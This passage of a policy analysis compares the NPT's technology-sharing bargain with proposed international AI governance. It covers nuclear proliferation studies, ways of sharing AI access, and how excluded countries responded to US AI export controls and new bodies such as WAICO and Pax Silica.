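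The comparison is imperfect because the 2010 sanctions were harsher and because Brazil and Turkey had just negotiated their own deal with Iran, which the new sanctions pushed aside. They felt slighted over their diplomacy, not over Article VI. Governments also consider their relations with the United States when they vote, so a yes vote does not prove enthusiasm. Still, these votes provide no evidence that better disarmament brought more support for enforcement, which agrees with Kroenig's result for the council over a much longer period.

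The evidence that unfairness made states refuse stricter rules is fairly strong. Brazil and Egypt have refused them for decades, although this hurt their relations with Washington, and neither seems to have been hiding a weapons programme. The evidence that unfairness made states less willing to punish cheats is weak. The evidence that it led states to start secret weapons programmes is weaker still, because security concerns explain nearly every case. Only one state has left the treaty in more than half a century, and it had other reasons. India is the exception, because the treaty's unfairness probably helped to keep it out, although fear of China mattered more.

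## Whether sharing the peaceful technology bought restraint

Proposals to trade AI restraint for access are modeled on Article IV of the NPT, which promises help with peaceful nuclear technology. Their prospects depend partly on whether nuclear help persuaded countries to forgo the bomb and whether it made a bomb easier to build for countries that wanted one anyway.

### Atoms for Peace

The policy of sharing peaceful nuclear technology is fifteen years older than the Nonproliferation Treaty. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The IAEA opened in 1957 to spread nuclear technology and check that nobody misused it, but it never became the large uranium store Eisenhower had described. *Lessons for AI Governance from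 Atoms for Peace* points out that the program was also a Cold War strategy, which strengthened American technological leadership and helped contain Soviet influence.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civil nuclear power seldom brings a country closer to a bomb, but first lists the ways it could. A civil programme trains physicists and engineers. Its reactors turn some of the uranium in their fuel into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract. The officials who run the programme may lobby for a weapon to increase their budget and prestige. A government can also use the programme to hide the purpose of sensitive equipment it orders from abroad.

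### India's test

Canada supplied India's CIRUS research reactor, and in 1956 the United States agreed to provide heavy water for it. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so CIRUS could run on natural uranium and India did not need enriched fuel from abroad. India promised to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, according to Schneider (1974), *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, an American diplomatic cable.

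The United States and India disagreed about what "peaceful" meant. In 1970 the United States told India that it would not consider any explosive made with CIRUS plutonium peaceful, whatever its purpose, and India did not accept this. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) shows that Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave India a similar warning. In February 1972 American analysts predicted that India would probably describe any test as peaceful and therefore allowed. They thought the risk of losing foreign nuclear help was one reason India might not test.

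India tested a device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union replaced it as a supplier. India also already had the reactor, a reprocessing plant and people who could run them, none of which Canada could take away.

India had not joined the NPT, so it did not break the Article IV bargain. But its case shows that the bargain was flawed, because countries could get much of the benefit without joining. Article III lets the treaty's parties sell nuclear equipment to outsiders, as long as safeguards cover what they sell. The United States did not require its customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants until 1978, and the other main suppliers did not until 1992. Access to nuclear technology was therefore a rather weak reason to join during the treaty's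 first two decades.

The test did make exporters more careful. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how he then secretly brought together the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France, which was outside the NPT, worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and agreed to take part only when Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus.

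Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1975 guidelines, members would require safeguards on a list of exports, show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and consult one another about risky customers. George Vest, a State Department official, judged that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons on its own.

The new rules also applied to NPT members that had done nothing wrong. Article IV had promised them "the fullest possible exchange" of technology, but a group of sellers that most of them did not belong to now decided which parts to withhold.

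### What the studies found

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, so he concluded that no nuclear help is "proliferation-proof".

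His explanation is that help makes a bomb cheaper to build, and a later crisis gives the government a reason to do so. In a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, he gives the example of American aid to Iran between 1957 and 1979, when the two countries were allies. The aid included a research reactor, fuel, and shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. From 1988 to 1992, Iran secretly extracted plutonium from fuel pellets it had irradiated in that reactor.

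Some kinds of nuclear help seem to raise the risk of proliferation more than others. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical aid in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). Miller reports that they found states were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons if they received aid with the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. Matthew Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb* makes the same connection for a narrower category of help, which covers enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs.

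Miller tested power stations specifically. He compared countries that had a power reactor running or under construction with countries that had neither.

| | With a power programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
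| Years under American nonproliferation sanctions while seeking the bomb | 29% | 8.9% |

The first row is weak evidence against nuclear power because it rests on only about four new weapons programmes in one group and eleven in the other. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. After adjusting for this, Miller estimated that a power programme raised the odds of seeking a bomb by about 40 percent, but the effect was not statistically significant. Basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Twenty-eight countries had a power programme and never pursued the bomb. Only Argentina was operating a power reactor before it began a weapons programme, and scholars dispute whether it ever meant to build a weapon.

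Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann's data include more than twenty countries that signed an agreement on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors such as CIRUS. Training, research reactors and fuel-cycle technology may well help a country towards a bomb even if a power station adds little.

### Why the direction of cause is hard to establish

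A government that already wants a bomb has reason to ask for civil help. Sweden designed its civil programme in the late 1940s partly to lay the foundation for a nuclear weapon. In such cases the wish for a weapon leads to the reactors, even though the reactors come before the weapons programme. Miller checked whether a country had a reactor the year before its weapons programme began, to avoid counting reactors that came after it. That does not exclude cases where the country's leaders wanted the bomb before they had the reactor.

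Danger can also lead to both. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that exporters gave nuclear help mainly for strategic reasons. An ally with a frightening neighbour is likely to receive help and likely to want a bomb, so the two would go together even if the help made no difference. (Selection can work the other way too. If exporters favour countries that have just accepted inspections, their help will look safer than it is.)

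The same study found very little evidence that concern about nonproliferation determined which countries got help. If suppliers seldom gave nuclear technology as a reward for restraint, the nuclear record provides little evidence of how well such a reward would work in an AI bargain.

As in the studies of the treaty itself, reclassifying a single country can change the result. Miller counts North Korea as having had no power programme, because construction of its power reactors stopped soon after it began. If North Korea is counted as having had one, half of the countries with a power programme got the bomb, compared with fewer than a third of those without one. Hymans (2011) even doubts that civil help reliably adds to a country's ability to build a bomb, and argues that in developing countries it may often reduce that ability.

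### Help that a supplier could stop

Miller thinks power programmes attract attention and make a country dependent on foreign suppliers, and that these effects offset the skills and materials the programmes provide.

The evidence is mixed on whether outside attention restrained countries with power reactors. American analysts seldom underestimated these countries' weapons programmes, but they overestimated them 48 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for other countries. This suggests that analysts were more suspicious of countries with power reactors but hardly more accurate about them. Suspicion can still restrain a government if it brings sanctions sooner.

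The evidence on dependence is more persuasive. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American pressure over Taiwan's nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to give in, because reactors would soon supply half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, though Washington had also threatened their military protection and foreign aid.

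Sweden ended up in a similar position. By 1963 its nuclear officials had decided that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense than reactors of their own design. The American fuel came with American inspections, and Washington kept its price low to encourage countries to make this choice.

These are favourable cases, since all three governments were friendly to the United States. Dependence was less effective at restraining countries in South Asia, where the United States waived sanctions on India and Pakistan once it had other priorities. Still, the cases suggest that peaceful technology restrained countries mainly by giving suppliers something to withhold, and much less by winning the recipients over.

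That kind of influence weakens when buyers can refuse strict terms and turn to another seller. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* argues that nonproliferation standards improve as American companies win more sales, because competitors would demand less. *Ukraine Won't Ignite a Nuclear Scramble* (2022) finds, however, that Washington has already lost some of its ability to dissuade countries from acquiring nuclear weapons by giving or denying civil nuclear help, because Russia and China have become stronger competitors.

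### Four ways of sharing AI

Some ways of sharing AI resemble the Canadian reactor, which India kept, and others resemble the American fuel, which Taiwan had to keep buying.

| What the supplier shares | Does the recipient gain the power to build AI? | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a model | A little, mainly through distillation | Yes, within hours |
| Chips | Yes, in proportion to the number of chips | Only by stopping new sales, unless the chips need a renewable licence to run |
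| Open weights | Partly: it can run and adapt the model, but may lack the chips and methods to train a better one | No |
| Income | Only if it can buy chips and hire engineers | It can stop future payments only |

Anthropic's shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June showed how fast a supplier can end hosted access, which is the use of a model over the internet. A hospital system that relied on a hosted model would be in Taiwan's position unless it could switch to another supplier or to an open-weight model of similar quality.

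Chips are closer to CIRUS, because a country can buy them for one purpose and use them for another. A government that bought 1,000 H100s to run medical software could instead use them to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that would take roughly three months. The supplier can threaten to withhold the next generation, and since chips age quickly, that threat is stronger than Canada's was. Fuhrmann wants nuclear customers to give up enrichment and reprocessing plants in return for help. Suppliers could likewise sell AI chips on condition that the buyer does no large training runs, but someone would have to monitor the chips.

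Open weights give a recipient the most secure access, because nobody can switch off a copy on the recipient's own computers. But they are useless as a reward for accepting limits on AI, because countries that reject every limit can download them too, much as India could import reactors without joining the NPT.

Income seems the safest benefit to share, but a country could use it to buy the others. With $1 billion, it could buy about 32,000 H100 chips at about $31,000 each, if it could find a seller. Whether shared income helps a country build its own AI therefore depends on the export rules. The nuclear studies suggest that technology transfer is the part of Adan and colleagues' framework most likely to conflict with the limits on dangerous capabilities, especially if it teaches people to train models as well as use them.

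A supplier is safer if it can withdraw access, but that makes the access worth less to the recipient. As an invented example that ignores interest, suppose a hosted model would bring a country benefits worth $1 billion a year for ten years. Guaranteed access would be worth $10 billion, but the expected value falls to about $4.5 billion if, each year after the first, there is a 20 percent chance that the supplier cuts the country off for good. To get the same restraint, the supplier would then have to offer more than twice as much or make its promise more reliable.

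Nuclear exporters faced this problem too, and the fuel bank that Iran's ambassador denounced in 2010 was one answer to it. The IAEA opened such a bank in Kazakhstan in 2019. A country that keeps its safeguards agreement can buy fuel there if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. An AI agreement could similarly let a neutral body decide when a supplier may withdraw a model, and reserve computing power elsewhere to run a replacement. But a frontier model would be harder to replace than uranium, because few companies could supply an equivalent. The most realistic reserve would be an open-weight model several months behind the best, which would protect the recipient from a sudden cutoff but also reduce the supplier's leverage.

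## How excluded countries see AI controls, and what they do about it

Governments that joined the NPT chose to accept an unequal rule. Most governments have never had such a choice about AI, because the United States restricts chips and models through its own export law. They can complain, look for other suppliers, or decline to help enforce the American rules. As with the NPT, their actions are better evidence of how they see the controls than their statements are.

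### The 2025 tiers

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 put ten EU members in its top tier and the other seventeen in the middle one. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) records members' complaint that this divided the EU's single market. On the day the rule was announced, two European commissioners said in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that Europe was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

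The limits were looser than these protests suggest. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), Wójtowicz and Zaręba of PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, explain that a middle-tier country such as Poland could import around 50,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 between 2025 and 2027. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under seven weeks. Most of this year's Claude models took less compute than that. PISM expected Poland to notice no effect in the short term, but worried about the country's later ability to build advanced models.

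Much of the anger was therefore about rank. The commissioners' argument was about Europe's place in the tiers and would not have helped India, Singapore or Saudi Arabia, which Bean lists among the other middle-tier countries in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*. South Korea's nuclear grievance was also mainly that Japan was treated better.

The complaints may have had some effect. The Commerce Department cited damage to diplomacy as one reason for abandoning the rule, and criticised it for "downgrading" dozens of countries "to second-tier status", as Total Telecom reported. But Nvidia and other American chipmakers also opposed the rule, so it is unclear how much the foreign protests mattered.

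### The June cutoff

Selective access to Anthropic's Mythos model prompted a different complaint. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026), Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, says he heard foreign diplomats grumble that Project Glasswing at first admitted only American participants. Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian analyst, argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* that selective release divides the world into countries that can prepare for a dangerous ability and those that learn about it afterwards. In Helen Toner's terms, Anthropic's partners get a longer adaptation buffer than everyone else.

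Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models just as it was beginning to widen. The Wire, an Indian news site, mentions an early-June report that India had joined the countries with access to an earlier version of Mythos. The European Commission had also recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The order of 12 June then barred access for foreign governments, companies and individuals. Toner told the newspaper that the order stopped allies from using the models for cyber defence just when they were supposed to.

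Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that it is "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that if others control your infrastructure, they can unplug it (Beatrice Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026)).

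France's AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, went further and questioned the danger itself. Its *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) traces the growing use of nuclear analogies to a strategy by large technology companies, under which "only a handful of actors" would hold the most advanced AI. The council says scientists are far from a consensus on the alleged danger. It also wants European governments to favour European suppliers, so it has an industrial interest in this view. But the argument matters for caps as well as for limits on spread, because someone who thinks the danger is mostly a sales strategy will see any restriction the leaders propose as a way to protect their revenue.

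Indian officials were quieter and more practical. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said that India was still seeking access to Mythos through Glasswing but could not wait for it. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that his ministry had begun testing critical software with other models, which he put at 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's ability. Gupta blamed Washington for keeping restrictions on Mythos 5 after lifting them on Fable 5, but the Commerce Secretary's letter of 30 June withdrew the controls on both models. India still had no access in early July because only the original Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

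An Indian lawyer quoted in the same article, Nikhil Narendran, wanted his country to ask for "allied-tier treatment" or at least published criteria. Like the European commissioners, he could accept a ranking of countries if India ranked higher and knew the rules. A limit on AI's spread with clear conditions for moving up would probably meet less resistance from countries like India than one that depends on Washington's discretion.

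Kerry expects the distrust to last. He was at the Commerce Department in 2013 when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to them, and foreigners concluded that it applied to people abroad. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and a third is under review.

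### What developing countries ask for

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in December 2024 that "a world of AI haves and have-nots" would be permanently unstable (quoted in Stauffacher). The phrase echoes complaints about the NPT, but most developing countries now want something different from what Mexico and Sweden wanted in 1967.

The clearest record of what excluded countries want comes from the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought delegations from 163 countries to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars compare the statements and find that governments disagreed about human rights, which the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention. Governments also proposed little about where they could make sure that AI does not threaten peace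 or security. The only recurring theme was access to the technology. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

These governments are asking for the equivalent of the NPT's Article IV, the promise of peaceful technology, much more than Article VI, the promise to disarm. Disarmament offered many non-nuclear states safety because they feared other countries' bombs. A government whose hospitals have no AI may worry more about missing the benefits than about an accident in California. A cap is therefore a weaker offer for the leading AI countries to make in return for restraint, unless more governments come to fear losing control of AI.

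Some UN advisers are trying to persuade excluded countries that more capable AI could be dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned in July that there is no scientific guarantee that such AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The South Centre, an intergovernmental research body for developing countries, is more concerned about money. Danish, one of its researchers, warns in *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026) that these countries could become permanent suppliers of data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere. Many also lack widespread internet access, with only 23 percent of people in low-income countries online, compared with 94 percent in high-income ones. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (South Centre, 2026),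 the organisation asked for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress", both of which the promises in Articles IV and VI of the NPT lacked.

Developing countries do not form a single bloc. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sorts them by what they can do and what they want.

| Type | Examples | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Use AI for economic development |
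| Rule-balancing | ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | Adapt outside rules on safety to the region |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia | Independent technology and rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Work through regional and UN bodies |

Africa reportedly has about 260 data centres, less than 6 percent of the American total. Countries with so few data centres need electricity, internet connections and trained staff before a frontier model is much use to them. In July Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch a commission of heads of state and company executives whose first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

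Cai and Guan predict that these countries will cooperate loosely on specific problems, such as affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. They do not expect the countries to become a "third pole" soon. China already supplies open models, but the prediction of loose cooperation is plausible anyway, because India and Fiji need very different things.

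### The organisations on offer

The UN has set up a scientific panel and a dialogue open to every country. The panel has forty members and a three-year mandate. Its co-chairs chose to make no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but participants in a Brookings discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that it has no mandate to meet after that. The United States took part only at working level.

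China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to an account by Fudan University. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones (AsiaOne, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*). Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Five Southeast Asian countries signed, including Indonesia and Malaysia, but India did not (Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*).

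In November, when the agreement had 38 founding members, China became the first to approve it. WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the agreement's stated aims, such as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", which are broad enough for almost any government to support.

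Participants in the Brookings discussion called WAICO largely an exercise in optics, with no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African membership is only partly right, because the ten African signatories were a third of the original founders, though less than a fifth of Africa's countries.

WAICO also serves China's interests. Xi Jinping says that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*), a principle that benefits China because it is in second place. Chinese companies gain customers abroad, and foreign governments that rely on Chinese AI have less reason to enforce American controls. So far China has helped other countries more by publishing open-weight models than through diplomatic promises. But participants at Brookings noticed that commercial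 pressure is leading Chinese companies to release some models in stages. A country that switched from American to Chinese AI could therefore find its access restricted again.

The main American counterpart is Pax Silica, an alliance Washington started in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. India joined in February, and Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

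People who want to avoid both camps have mostly just made proposals. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Nugraha proposes a Digital Non-Aligned Movement, in which developing countries would warn one another about AI risks and bargain together. India's AI summit in February drew delegations from more than 100 countries, so there is an audience for such ideas.

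| Body | Who supports it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | First report published in July; three-year mandate |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly, by consensus | Second and last mandated session in May 2027 |
| WAICO | China and 37 other founding members | China has approved the agreement; not fully operational |
| Pax Silica | United States and partners, 24 signatories in all | Second summit held in June; first small grants on offer |
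| Middle-power computing pool | A German member of the European Parliament | Proposal |
| Digital Non-Aligned Movement | An Indonesian analyst | Proposal |

None of these bodies takes part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Bengio told Fortune that he does not want "two hegemons who each control part of the world". Even people who support a cap worry that two governments that agreed on one could also agree to keep everyone else behind.

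### Chinese models and national computing

Indian companies are considering Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned in 2025 that ranking countries would push those in the middle towards open models, with China as the leading supplier. But Jaspreet Bindra, a consultant whom Gupta interviewed, gives commercial reasons for the interest: the Chinese models cost less to run on Indian computers, carry no recurring fees, and are easy to customise. Those reasons would apply whatever a company thought of US policy.

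The June cutoff added a concern about reliability. To use invented figures, suppose an American model is worth $100,000 a year more to a company than a Chinese one, and a sudden shutdown would cost the company $1 million. The company should switch if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 10 percent a year, even if it doesn't resent American policy.

Usage data could help separate the two motives. American and foreign customers lost Fable on the same day and both got it back in July, but only the foreign customers learned that Washington wanted to exclude them. If Indian companies have since moved away from Anthropic faster than similar American companies, distrust of Washington is a likely reason, though fear of another order aimed at foreigners would have the same effect. Any such shift could last, because companies that leave have to test new models and obtain fresh regulatory approval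 before they can return. India is, by industry estimates, Anthropic's second-largest market.

Governments are complaining, but they are also spending money on their own AI. Kerry counts some 46 countries funding about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, which aim to give a country control over its AI. Danish cites a forecast that countries will spend around $1.3 trillion on such efforts by 2030.

The European Commission published its plan for chips, data centres and software, worth an estimated €422 billion over ten years, on 3 June. That was nine days before the American order, so the plan was probably not a reaction to the cutoff. Chatham House attributes the wider push for self-reliance mainly to a worsening security climate, in which governments will accept more expensive or less mature technology to avoid depending on others. As with nuclear weapons, governments seem to be acting more out of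 fear than out of a sense of unfairness.

European governments have also promised more than they have done. The Commission has not said how it will finance the plan, and only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, said in an interview that the Commission had weakened an earlier version under American pressure. In India, the cutoff prompted a proposal for a fund of ₹500 billion a year, or about $5 billion (The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). National data centres would not end dependence on the United States as long as governments fill them with Nvidia chips that need American permission to be exported.

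### Bargaining over chips

Governments have mostly tried to get better terms from Washington rather than refuse its conditions. Pax Silica held its second summit on 25 and 26 June, while the order on Fable was still in force. Ten new partners joined, including Germany, the Netherlands, Greece and the European Union. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Two weeks of talk about kill switches had not deterred them and may have given them another reason to join.

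Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia signed the WAICO agreement in July. Since November, Washington has required special licences for chips going to these three countries, among others. The licence rule came too late to have caused them to join, but it gives them a new grievance, and Washington needs their help.

American controls depend on other countries' help because smugglers can change routes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after Washington restricted chip sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023. Carnegie expected new controls in Southeast Asia to move the trade again, perhaps to India or Latin America. If smugglers can use five countries and four inspect every shipment, most of the chips may go through the fifth.

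Asking Malaysia to help stop AI chip smuggling is the closest AI equivalent to the Additional Protocol, the stricter nuclear inspections that Brazil and Egypt have refused. Malaysian customs officers would do the work, while most of the benefit would go to the United States. A government can enforce the controls loosely with few consequences and without breaking any promise, so resentment would be most likely to matter here. There is no clear sign of that yet, since profit is enough to explain the smuggling through Malaysia.

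A limit on the spread of AI gives excluded countries less reason to cooperate than the NPT did, and more ways around it. A country that gave up nuclear weapons usually gained some safety because its neighbours gave them up too, but a country that goes without advanced chips gets no such assurance. Excluded countries can also get most of what they want by downloading published AI models for free, whereas states that refused the nuclear powers' terms had no comparable alternative.

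### Whose consent each limit needs

Excluded countries' bargaining power varies widely. The Netherlands and Japan make chipmaking machines, and Taiwan and South Korea make chips and memory. Malaysia and the Gulf states host data centres. India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria have some of the largest or fastest-growing groups of users, which gives them leverage that Yadav (2026), in *Global AI*, calls "substantial but largely unrealised". Threatening to close a market is much harder than threatening to withhold a licence for a chipmaking machine, because millions of people and companies would have to give up a product they like.

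| Countries | Does a spread limit need their consent? | Does a cap need their consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea | Yes, to control chips and the machines that make them | Not to start one, but they could deny chips to a country that refused it |
| China | Not for chip controls; yes for a limit on open-weight models | Yes |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, the UAE and other hosts or transit countries | Yes, to stop smuggling and monitor rented chips | Yes, if companies train large models there |
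| India, Brazil, Indonesia and other large markets | Yes, if the limit covers resale or the use of open models | Not at first; probably later |
| Most other countries | Only if smugglers move there | Not for years |

China's place in the table is awkward for American policy because the United States can restrict chips without China's consent but cannot stop Chinese companies from publishing their models. A limit on AI's spread meant to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists therefore needs China's consent almost as much as a cap does.

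A cap could start with very few signatures, since only American and Chinese companies are close to the frontier. That makes a cap easier to agree on but gives other countries little influence over its terms. In 1967 Mexico and Sweden could amend the superpowers' draft treaty because the superpowers needed the votes of non-aligned states. The United States and China would not need those votes to agree on an AI cap, at least in the first years.

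Training gets cheaper every year, so if the cap lasted, many more companies and governments would be able to afford runs that only the leading companies can afford today. The cap would then need cooperation from India, Brazil and dozens of other countries, including many that had no part in writing it. Washington and Beijing would have good reason to bring these countries in early, while access to chips and models is still valuable enough to offer in return.
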